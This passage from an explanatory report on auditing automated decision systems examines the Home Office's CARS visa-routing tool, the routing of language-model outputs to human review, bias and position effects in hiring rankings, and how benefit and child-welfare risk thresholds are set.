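The new system, now called the *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (CARS), sorts applications by how difficult the decision is likely to be. In the first version, staff checked each application against four criteria: recent travel to or residence in certain countries, a trip costing no more than a tenth of annual income, two years in work, and a stay of under a month. Applications that met at least three were classed as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, while the rest were classed as "complex" and went to a more senior one.

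In late 2021 the Home Office partly automated the process and began using nationality again, under a ministerial authorisation that permits closer examination of applicants from listed countries. It also added *risk profiles*, combinations of characteristics that send an application straight to the complex queue.

Neal (2023), who had succeeded Bolt as chief inspector, inspected CARS between December 2022 and January 2023 for *An inspection of visit visa operations*. His inspection is an example of an upstream audit because it tested the routing itself and examined how staff used it and how long people waited in each queue.

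#### Accuracy

Inspectors drew a random sample of 100 visit visa applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022. Staff and software routed 96 correctly. Three started in the right queue, but staff should later have moved them. One went to the non-complex queue without meeting the criteria, and the case notes recorded this but not the reason. Given the sample size, the true share of correctly routed cases is probably between 90% and 99%.

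This result concerns whether staff and software applied the criteria, not whether the criteria identify difficult cases. Among all applications received that day, junior officers moved 529 to the complex queue and kept 3,091, so they passed on about 15% of the applications that had come to them as simple. Some of these moves may have been unnecessary. Junior officers rarely heard what became of the cases, and one said they would pass an application on if it matched a few indicators from the risk profiles.

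One risk profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain type of location. The justification was that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. At that rate, the profile sends about 16 people who would not claim asylum to the slower queue for every one who would. Neal expected the Home Office to find narrower criteria.

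Routing also depended on the clerks who uploaded the applications. They typed in details such as income and employment status, with a target of 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon. One told inspectors, "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words". Officers complained of a growing number of errors. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 96 files out of 100 were correct, although the complaints came from two British centres and the sample was worldwide.

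In Liverpool, a team leader told clerks by email to leave out additional income from investments, friends and family. An instruction like this can move applicants to another queue without any change to the software. A small software change can also move them. Croydon staff told Bolt's inspectors that temporarily deleting one question had turned some green applications amber. An auditor should therefore check staff emails as well as the log of software changes.

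#### Delay

Neal's figures for 1 November show how long applicants waited:

| | Non-complex | Complex | Moved from non-complex to complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 3,091 | 2,660 | 529 |
| Decided within 15 working days | 91.9% | 50.4% | 29.9% |
| Decided later | 7.5% | 48.0% | 66.0% |
| Undecided on 31 December | 0.6% | 1.6% | 4.2% |

The published standard was fifteen working days, and applicants in every queue paid the same standard fee. The Home Office's equality assessments stated that routing would have a minimal effect on service, but Neal did not consider this reasonable. Because some risk profiles depend on nationality, the delay also affects some nationalities more than others.

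#### Influence on the decision

In 81% of the sampled files, inspectors saw no evidence that routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19%, the officer had written that they took the routing result into account. Staff said this was standard wording, and the Home Office added that the result had to be noted to show that an officer of the right grade had decided the case. Neal thought the wording conflicted with guidance on confirmation bias.

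Neither percentage measures influence. An officer may be swayed by the label without writing about it, or may ignore it and still paste in the standard sentence. The interviews and observations are also inconclusive. Several officers said they paid no attention to the result, and inspectors who watched officers decide complex cases saw no sign that they considered it, but the officers knew they were being watched. One manager said the routing "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to", while other managers wanted officers to see the information about known risks behind the routing.

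Random re-routing would provide better evidence, and the staffing rules allow it in one direction. Senior officers may decide any application, so an auditor could mark a random selection of non-complex applications as complex and send them to senior officers. Junior officers may not decide complex cases, so sending them complex applications marked as non-complex would require trial decisions.

Junior officers also may not refuse anyone. They can grant a visa or pass the application to a senior officer, so an applicant who starts with a junior officer is normally refused only if two officials have doubts, while in the complex queue one official's doubts are enough. Routing could therefore affect the chance of refusal even if every officer ignored the label. The auditor has to compare final outcomes, including those of applications that a junior officer passed to a senior one.

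#### Workarounds

Inspectors found several practices outside the official system:

- At one centre, staff had noticed that officers often moved simple applications from certain locations to the complex queue. They began to ignore the tool's result for those locations and sent the applications straight to senior officers.
- One centre kept a shared electronic notebook of warning signs to guide extra checks. Some entries referred to characteristics that equality law protects, but nobody had assessed their effect on equality.
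- One centre required officers to consult a senior caseworker about every first-time traveller from Africa. Inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this.
- Staff had stopped carrying out the checks that certain risk profiles required until an officer had decided the case. If the officer wanted to refuse, no check took place. If the officer wanted to grant the visa, the application went for checking.

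The last of these saved work, and a senior manager had approved it. But it meant a check could turn a planned grant into a refusal and never the reverse, so an applicant might be refused over a doubtful payslip that a call to the employer would have confirmed.

Staff may keep their own list because the official system has no place for something they know, not because they are careless. The notebook contained an intelligence alert about a threat that Neal considered real. Intelligence staff had also proposed a new risk profile, with what they described as strong evidence, but the managers of CARS rejected it as too narrow. The auditor should report such a list and find out why the official system lacked the information.

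Neal called the operation "refreshingly well-run", according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office Visas, Status*. His inspectors found that CARS generally sent work to the right staff, but they saw little evidence that the Home Office was checking the tool sufficiently.

### CARS since the inspection

In April 2023 the Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations and made CARS permanent. It reminded staff to follow published guidance and required central approval for local instructions. It also introduced fortnightly meetings about the tool and revised its system for checking decisions.

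The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (May 2023) forbids officers to use the routing result as a basis for their decision. It also gives all senior officers access to the risk profiles so that they understand why an application came to them. A senior officer who follows the guidance therefore has to know the reason for suspicion and disregard it when deciding the application. An experiment would be needed to test whether people can do this.

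The method has spread to other visas. UK Visas and Immigration applied it to students from August 2023 (*Complexity application routing solution*, 2023). In April 2025 the Home Office extended it to marriage and family visas (*Complexity application routing solution (family migration)*, 2025) and to the relatives of refugees (*Complexity application routing solution*, 2025). The family version does not differentiate by nationality. An application reaches its simple queue only if it has one strong indicator, such as a spouse serving in the armed forces, or all 11 weaker ones. The visit version requires three out of nine.

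The minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament that neither the streaming tool nor CARS for visit visas used AI (Malhotra, 2024, in *Visas*). An audit limited to systems that their owners call AI would miss both.

### When a language model's score does the routing

CARS applies fixed criteria, so an auditor can work through them by hand. Other organisations use a language model to process documents and send its less certain answers to a person. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how this kind of routing rule behaves when the model's set-up changes.

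She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. She used eight configurations that different organisations might reasonably choose. Some included examples in the prompt, and one had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy hardly varied, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different configurations.

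Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight, sending an answer to a person if the model's score for it was below 0.99. The share of answers sent to review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

| | Standard configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Sent to review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on answers not sent to review | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Wrong answers that no reviewer would see | about 126 | about 372 |

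The last row can be calculated from the others, if "wrong" means different from the human label. A buyer who compared only the accuracy figures would see two nearly identical products, but under the same review rule, one would let through about three times as many errors as the other. The organisation might narrow this difference by choosing a better cut-off for each configuration, but it would first have to notice the difference.

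The routing was hypothetical and no reviewer saw the answers, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have corrected. Nobody had calibrated the scores by checking that answers with a score of 0.99 were right 99% of the time. When the model reasoned before answering, the score may have come from a point in the text before the final answer, which could explain why it was almost always close to one. The study also covers only one task and one model, and human coders can be wrong. The experiment shows that a review rule can behave very differently after a change of prompt, but not how often this happens in public services.

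Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents that set out how to test or record AI in public services. Both sets call for testing and human oversight, and some British guidance recommends running the same prompt several times. But the documents do not consistently require organisations to report how they use a score to send answers to review. Yorke did not examine what organisations do in practice.

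An auditor can run a similar test without waiting for such a requirement. The organisation puts a few hundred cases with known answers through the old and new versions of its prompt, and the auditor counts how many cases each version sends to a reviewer and how many of the errors are among them.

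## Reviewing how cases are ranked and shortlisted

The order of the review queue hardly matters at the benefits office, where reviewers clear it within two days, but recruiters often never reach the end of theirs. Huntress, a cybersecurity company, gets between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*. A recruiter who has four hours and spends two minutes on each résumé can read 120. If 1,200 people applied, the order of the list determines which tenth she reads, however careful she is. The ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes* reports that British employers mostly use scoring and ranking tools early, before an applicant has direct contact with a person.

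### Position bias and exposure

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the *position bias* of a place in a ranking as the share of users who examine the item there. *Exposure* is the attention that a person or item receives because of its place. Researchers can measure exposure with eye-tracking or estimate it by swapping items in the ranking.

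Without such measurements, researchers often use a formula from web search, which gives the item in place *k* a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *k*). First place has a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) applies this kind of weight to an example with six applicants for a software job, where an applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable.

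| Place | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The women's average relevance is 4% lower than the men's, but their average exposure is 45% lower (0.39 against 0.71). Singh and Joachims report the exposure gap as 30%, which is close to the difference between the two averages (0.32).

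In this example, equalizing exposure would reduce the list's value to employers only slightly. If the site showed the men first to half of the employers and the women first to the other half, both groups would have an average exposure of 0.55. The average value of a list, measured as the sum of each applicant's relevance times exposure, would fall by about 0.6%.

The formula is only a proxy for recruiters' behaviour, which varies with the task. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) had 142 online participants shortlist one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. Participants made 31% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when the candidates were similarly suitable and 18% when they differed widely, compared with the 50% expected if position and merit had no effect. The share was 27% when the screen showed full profiles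 and 22% when participants had to click for details. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference.

These percentages overstate the effect of position, because the rankings generally put better-rated candidates higher. To find out how much of the drop comes from position alone, an auditor has to reorder the same candidates.

### Where the list stops

A shortlist is the extreme case of unequal exposure. If employers see only the first three applicants in the table, the men each have a weight of 1 and the women each have a weight of 0. The first woman then cannot get the job, although her relevance differs from the third man's by only one hundredth.

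The trade publication Chief Talent Officer gives the example of a tool that ranks 600 applicants and takes 450 of them off the list that the hiring manager sees. She looks through the other 150, invites eight people to an interview and offers one of them the job. A company can end up with this arrangement through small configuration changes, the last of which may trigger automatic rejection emails. The auditor can use the dates of those changes to reconstruct how this happened, and should ask whether recruiters can still open the removed applicants' files.

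### Running the same case twice

The simplest test of a ranking is to put the same applicants through the software again. If nothing about them or the job has changed, the order should stay the same. The auditor counts how many names enter or leave the top 20 and notes the largest change in any applicant's rank.

Privacy International ran a version of this test on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026, and published the results in July. The group opened free trial accounts as an employer and created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). Two staff members played the applicants, one for each job. Each used a plain CV they had written themselves to apply once to each of the ten listings for their job, and then ten times to a single listing. They also applied once to each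 of the ten listings with a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement.

According to Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, Talenteria scored the same legal CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist CV between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent with the technologist's own CV, giving it a 28% match in eight cases out of ten, but it gave identical copies of the ChatGPT version both 55% and 78%. Staff members also gave scripted answers in 16 video sessions with Talenteria's AI interviewer, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

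The group then set Talenteria to reject applications that scored below 6 and to send those between 6 and 9 to interview. Because the scores vary this much, the same CV can lead to an interview or a rejection. The platform also didn't follow the rule. All the technologist applications scored below 6, but it rejected only two. Both scored 2.83, but it didn't reject others with the same score. Two legal applications that scored below 6 ended up in no category, as did one that scored 7.

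Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluation may vary somewhat, and that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It said it could not comment conclusively on each result without the test data. It has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5. It bases its scores on more specific job requirements than before and lets recruiters override those scores. It also said the tool is not meant to be the sole basis for a rejection. Manatal did not reply.

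The test used only two people's CVs, and the product has since changed, so it doesn't show how often real applicants lose an interview by chance. It also measured scores, not ranks. A rerun that raised every applicant's score by one point would leave the ranking unchanged, but many applicants would change places if their scores varied independently. A range of 1.73 across ten scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56. With independent variation of that size, if two applicants' average scores were half a point apart, the one with the lower average would come out ahead in about one run in four.

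Talenteria's point about human reviewers is reasonable. An auditor can check it by giving recruiters the same CV twice, some weeks apart, mixed in with many other CVs. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so results like these may soon be out of date.

### Changing one irrelevant detail

A ranking can be repeatable and still depend on details irrelevant to the job. To test for this, the auditor makes copies of an application that differ in only one such detail, like the name, and compares their ranks.

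Privacy International's comparison of CVs shows why a test should change only one thing between versions. Both platforms scored the ChatGPT versions higher, although one of those versions still contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". The group suspected that keyword matching was the reason, and Talenteria agreed that a CV tailored to the advertisement can appear to fit better because it has more matching terms. But the two versions differed in authorship, wording and detail, so the test can't show which of these raised the score.

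In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. One applicant's profile stayed fixed, while the other's came in eight versions, with names that signalled a Black or white man or woman and graduation dates that implied an age under 35 or over 45. Each model saw every pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

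The researchers tested each model before and after *post-training*, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The post-trained versions were better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. But they were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. They also agreed with one another more often. The share of applicants the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. All ten were open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

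An auditor should not assume the direction of a bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's evaluation of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. The paper also cites a study in which ChatGPT, when assessing candidates, reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields.

The irrelevant detail can also be the résumé's layout or wording. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote up the same invented qualifications in several ways and discarded any version that altered the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model they tested, reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates when only the presentation changed. Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%, though both are small, older models.

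### Separating place from merit

An auditor can measure how much an applicant's position affects the ranking by keeping the applications the same and changing only their order. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit from November, did this with four language models that compared résumés in pairs. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it was listed second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it was listed first, so the weaker résumé usually won because it was listed second.

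Two numbers are enough to separate the model's preference between two résumés from the effect of their order. Let *f* be the share of runs with résumé A first in which the model picks A, and *s* the same share when A is second. The average, (*f* + *s*)/2, is A's success rate with the effect of order balanced out. Half the difference, (*s* − *f*)/2, is how much being second adds to that rate. If *f* is 45% and *s* is 80%, A's success rate averages 62.5%, and being second adds 17.5 percentage points.

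Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, describe how models may neglect documents in the middle of a long input, or favour a candidate because of a label such as "A". To check for both effects, the auditor can move one résumé through every place in the list while the others keep their order, then put it back and change only its label. Running the list several times in random order and averaging the ranks is a partial remedy, but it takes more computing time.

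The auditor can run the same test with people by showing half of the recruiters the software's order and the other half a shuffled one, then comparing how often each group opens the same profile. As with re-routing, the auditor should use closed vacancies or trial decisions if a shuffled list could keep someone from getting a job.

### Selection rates at every stage

These experiments show the effects a ranking can have, but the auditor needs counts from each stage to see how it affected real applicants. *Auditing as policy* (O'Neill, 2023) describes a hiring tool that scores candidates and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers. It lists three possible measures of a gender gap: the average score, the share in each tier and the share invited to interview. Each measure can show a gap that the others miss.

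Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer, half from group A and half from group B. Software picks the top 100, and a recruiter opens 40 of those applications.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | 500 | |
| In the top 100 | 65 (13% of applicants) | 35 (7%) | 0.54 |
| Opened by the recruiter | 30 (46% of those in the top 100) | 10 (29%) | 0.62 |
| Invited to interview | 9 (30% of those opened) | 3 (30%) | 1.00 |
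| Hired | 3 (33% of those invited) | 1 (33%) | 1.00 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives 0.33, so an applicant from group B is a third as likely to be hired. The recruiter treats the two groups alike once she opens their files. The gap comes partly from the shortlist and partly from the order within it, since she started at the top and stopped at 40. An audit of the offers alone would compare three hires with one, which is too few to conclude anything.

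### Four million applications through one vendor

Even stage-by-stage counts can hide a problem if the auditor pools different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of other players. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The researchers count applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because an average of 2,404 people applied for each position and employers were unlikely to consider anyone the software had not recommended.

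Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which US agencies see a warning sign. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no cause for concern. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

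Totals can hide gaps between men and women in individual jobs because a disadvantage in one job offsets an advantage in another. If software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall recommendation rates could still be equal. The researchers therefore want auditors to measure each position separately, and they note that New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to pool data across positions.

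Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the researchers applied a statistical correction. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. Most applicants did not state their race, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 did. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but doesn't by itself make a practice illegal.

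The second finding is that people who applied to several positions were rejected from all of them more often than if the decisions were independent. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data, the share would be about 3%. For a more exact baseline, the researchers compared one person's results at several firms with those of different people, each applying to one of the firms. People were rejected everywhere more often than this baseline predicts, however many applications they made. One reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so similar models received the same data about that person.

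For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of complete rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks, so the comparison isn't exact.

Repeated rejection could also be correct if some people were unsuited to every job they applied for, and the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. However, when they had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant received at least 52 recommendations. In a simulation where people applied more widely, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Only someone with data from several employers, such as the vendor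 or a regulator, can test for this pattern, because it can't be detected in one employer's records.

### Running the old and new methods together

Before introducing a ranking tool, an employer can compare it with the existing method. The consulting firm West Monroe did this for six months with an AI tool from the recruiting platform Gem, according to IT Brew. The tool left out candidates whom West Monroe's reviewers preferred, and the company worked with Gem to adjust the algorithm to the firm's standards. West Monroe now runs similar tests twice a year.

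When the software and the recruiters shortlist different people, the disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong. If the recruiters have always overlooked people with unusual careers, adjusting the software to match the recruiters' choices will preserve the habit. The auditor can concentrate on the candidates whom only one method selected. If two lists of 50 share 35 names, 30 people appear on just one of them. Someone who doesn't know which list each person came from can assess all 30. The auditor should add to this group a few people whom neither method picked, since both may miss the same kind of candidate.

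### What a fairer order can and cannot repair

When an audit finds that one group gets too little exposure, a common remedy is *fair ranking*, an algorithm that moves some of the group's members up the list. A person's chance of selection is the chance that a reviewer examines them multiplied by the chance that the reviewer then selects them. Reranking mainly changes the chance of being examined.

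Suppose a recruiter examines 80% of group A and selects a quarter of those, and examines 40% of group B and selects a fifth. The overall selection rates are 20% and 8%. If a fair ranking leads the recruiter to examine 60% of each group, the rates become 15% and 12%. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 3, and the remaining gap comes from the recruiter's own preference.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju's *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) reports an experiment in which 1,079 participants chose candidates from a platform's own ranking, a random ranking or a fair ranking. Fair ranking generally helped the underrepresented group, but how much it helped depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles.

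Fabris and colleagues compared candidates with European and non-European names. When the order followed suitability, the two groups had nearly equal exposure, but participants were 12% less likely to shortlist the non-Europeans. An order that favoured Europeans widened the gap to 22%, and one that favoured non-Europeans by the same amount reduced it to 1%. The favourable order offset the disadvantage non-Europeans had at equal exposure, without giving them an advantage in selection.

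Much of that disadvantage fell on recent migrants. Participants shortlisted 18% of the non-Europeans who had studied and worked in Europe, about the same as the Europeans (17%), but only 12% of those with foreign employers and universities. The recent migrants' profiles also used less common terms for the same skills, and raters who could not see names or institutions had already scored them slightly lower. Standardizing job titles might help them as much as ranking them higher. The participants were online workers, not professional recruiters, so the effects may differ in size in a real personnel department.

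### Rankings inside a case file

Software also ranks information about a single person. When the benefits office's summary tool finds 50 passages in a claimant's file and uses ten, it makes a shortlist. The first line of the summary gets the most exposure, while the employer's letter, three clicks away, gets very little. A log of exclusions would record what the tool dropped, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the tool chose passages by relevance or by where they appeared.

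In at least some kinds of documents, the position of information affects how language models summarise it. *ARC* (2025) found that models' summaries of long legal cases covered important arguments near the beginning and end better than those in the middle. The reference summaries of the same cases showed this pattern less strongly. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment in which summaries of tweets in different dialects could favour whichever group came first.

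The evidence is mixed, however. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) changed whether a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first in a set of news stories, and found little effect on the summaries' scores. They typically differed by less than 0.02 on ROUGE-1, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text. But two summaries can have similar scores even if only one contains the sentence that decides a claim.

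Changing how a model is trained can reduce its tendency to favor evidence from certain parts of a document. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), training on documents with shuffled sections made some models draw their evidence more evenly from the whole text, but it also lowered the quality of the evidence and citations.

The auditor can test the office's own tool with files in which someone has marked the decisive document. For the claimant who lost her job, this is the employer's letter. The auditor has the tool summarize her file 20 times with the letter first among the 14 documents and 20 times with it eighth. If 18 summaries in the first set mention the letter and only seven in the second do, the order in which a clerk scanned her documents affects what the reviewer reads.

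## Reviewing how thresholds are set

The benefits office's model gives every claim a score, but the head of fraud control chose the score at which review begins, 0.65. Another manager with the same model could have chosen 0.55, and hundreds of people who were paid at once would have waited for a reviewer. A threshold is a policy choice because it determines how many wrongful payments the office will accept to spare eligible people a check. An auditor can start with simple arithmetic to find out whether there were reasons for the choice.

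### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *b* the benefit of stopping a wrongful payment and *c* the cost of a review. The average review of such a claim saves *p* × *b*, so it is worth doing if *pb* is greater than *c*. Dividing by *b* gives the break-even probability, *p*∗:

*p*∗ = *c*/*b*

If a review costs £100 and stopping a wrongful payment saves £1,000, *p*∗ is 10%. Reviewing a claim with a 30% probability of error saves £300 on average, three times the cost of the review. Reviewing one with a 5% probability saves only £50. These figures hold only if reviewers catch every wrongful payment. If they catch 80%, reviewing a wrongful payment saves £800 on average and *p*∗ rises to 12.5%.

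The rule uses a probability, and a score of 0.65 doesn't necessarily mean a 65% chance of error. The office has to look up how many past claims with scores near 0.65 were wrong. If 18% were, the office is reviewing only claims with at least an 18% chance of error, although its own costs suggest a cutoff of 10%.

### When staffing sets the threshold

The usual reason for such a gap is a shortage of staff. If reviewers can handle only 3,000 claims, a manager can sort all 10,000 by score and put the threshold at the 3,000th. The last claim reviewed has an 18% probability of error, so the office acts as if a stopped payment were worth about £556 (£100 ÷ 0.18) rather than £1,000. Reviewing the next claim would cost £100 and save an expected sum of almost £180, but nobody has time to do it, which is useful information for whoever sets the staffing budget.

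A threshold that depends on capacity also moves with the workload. If a factory closure brings in 15,000 claims and staff can still review only 3,000, the threshold has to rise. The office may then pay a claim in February without review when it would have checked an identical claim in January. This can be a reasonable way to run an office, but a policy document would be inaccurate if it described the threshold as the level at which a claim becomes suspicious.

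### Counting the cost to eligible people

So far the calculation has left out the claimants. Let *h* be the harm to an eligible person from being checked, such as the delay and the worry. A claim has a probability of 1 − *p* of being correct, so a review is worth doing if *pb* is greater than *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*. The break-even probability becomes:

*p*∗ = (*c* + *h*)/(*b* + *h*)

If the office values that harm at £100, *p*∗ is £200 ÷ £1,100, or about 18%. The same threshold could therefore come from a staff shortage or from a deliberate decision to protect eligible claimants. To tell which, the auditor needs the minutes or emails from when the office set the threshold.

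There is no market price for *h*. A two-day wait may cause a claimant without savings to miss a rent payment, while having no effect on one with savings. An office that never discusses *h* and leaves it out of the calculation is still setting it at zero.

### Questions about a cut-off

For each threshold in scope, the auditor should find out:

- who chose it, and whether that person had the authority to set policy;
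- what evidence they used;
- when it last changed, and whether the model or its inputs have changed since;
- what happens to cases just above and just below it;
- how the results would move if it shifted;
- whether the same score means the same risk in different groups of people.

Documents and interviews can answer the first three questions. Sometimes the number is the supplier's default, and nobody in the office chose it. A threshold can also become outdated without anyone changing it. In Yorke's experiment, the same cut-off sent very different shares of answers to review when the prompt changed.

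Claims that score 0.64 and 0.66 are nearly alike, so if the threshold lies between them, a large difference in what happens to the claimants probably comes from the threshold. To check for this, the auditor can compare waiting times and the number of people who give up on their claims. An unusual cluster of claims at 0.64 is also worth investigating, since staff may be editing forms until the score drops below the threshold.

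To see how results would move, the auditor does a *sensitivity analysis*, which recalculates them under different assumptions. For the benefits office it might look like this:

| Probability at the threshold | 10% | 18% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Ineligible claims found | 1,100 | 900 | 650 |
| Eligible people checked | 3,400 | 2,100 | 1,150 |
| Savings minus cost of reviews | £650,000 | £600,000 | £470,000 |
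| The same, minus £100 per eligible person checked | £310,000 | £390,000 | £355,000 |

On money alone, 10% is the best of the three thresholds, as the first formula predicts. Lowering the threshold from 18% to 10% would find 200 more ineligible claims but put 1,300 more eligible people through a check. If each check on an eligible person counts as £100 of harm, 18% is the best threshold. The same is true for any value of *h* between about £38 and £137, so managers who disagree about the figure may still agree on the threshold.

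The first column is less certain than the others, because it includes 1,500 claims that nobody reviewed.

### Equal hit rates, different thresholds

The *hit rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer finds what they were looking for. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing hit rates between groups to detect discrimination, a method known as the *outcome test*. If searches of one group succeed less often, the searchers are probably acting on weaker evidence against that group.

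In the benefits office, the hit rate is 30% in both groups, so the outcome test finds nothing wrong. But suppose the reviewed claims have the following mix of risks:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims just above the threshold | 500, of which 24% are wrong | 500, of which 12% are wrong |
| Claims further above it | 500, of which 36% are wrong | 1,500, of which 36% are wrong |
| Refused | 120 + 180 = 300 | 60 + 540 = 600 |
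| Hit rate | 30% | 30% |

The office applies the same review threshold, a score of 0.65, to everyone. Because the model is not calibrated across groups, that score corresponds to a 24% risk in group A and a 12% risk in group B. Someone in group B with a 15% risk faces a review, while someone in group A with the same risk gets paid immediately. Group B has more high-risk claims, which raise its average risk to 30% and conceal the difference.

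Statisticians call this problem *inframarginality*. A hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, whereas the threshold affects the people at the margin. The error can also go the other way. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) describes a hypothetical case in which officers search any driver with more than a 10% chance of carrying contraband. They treat the races identically, but the hit rate is lower for Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly indicates bias. In an example from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), search rates and hit rates both suggest discrimination against one group, although officers search the other group on less evidence (a 25% chance of guilt instead of 30%).

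A *threshold test* estimates the thresholds themselves. The model in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) assumes that each person has some risk of carrying contraband, and that officers search anyone whose risk exceeds a threshold for that person's race and location. The search rate is then the share of people above the threshold, and the hit rate is their average risk. The test finds the thresholds and risk distributions that best fit both rates across many locations. Different thresholds can produce the same two rates, so the answer depends partly on which distribution shapes the model allows.

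This method suits police searches, where nobody records how strongly the officer suspected each person. A software auditor usually has the scores and can examine cases near the threshold directly. If the auditor checked 200 claims scoring just above 0.65 from each group and found error rates of 24% and 12%, the difference would be 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points.

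### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In child welfare, both kinds of mistake are far more serious. A missed case can leave a child in danger, but investigations also burden families, who describe them as frightening and invasive. More than three million American children are the subject of an investigation each year, and most cases close without a finding of maltreatment, according to Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) in *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk*.

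Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk model since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate, or "screen in". State law requires staff to investigate every report of abuse, so the model affects only the other reports. According to an older version of the county Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county introduced the model because staff had been screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

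#### From probability to default decision

The model estimates the probability that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. Software converts this into a score from 1 to 20, where each score covers 5% of the children's records in test data from 2010 to 2014. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated risk is in the top 5% of those records, but fewer than half of the children with that score are removed.

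The tool then gives the whole household the highest score of any child in it. If that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the case falls under the "high-risk protocol", and the default is to investigate. The county has called this a "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors can override it. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. In both cases the call screener sees a label instead of the number.

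Using the highest score among a household's children makes the threshold less selective than it looks. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of the children's records. If siblings' scores were independent, 39% of households with three children (1 − 0.85³) and 56% of those with five would reach 18, compared with 15% of those with one. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and much of their data.

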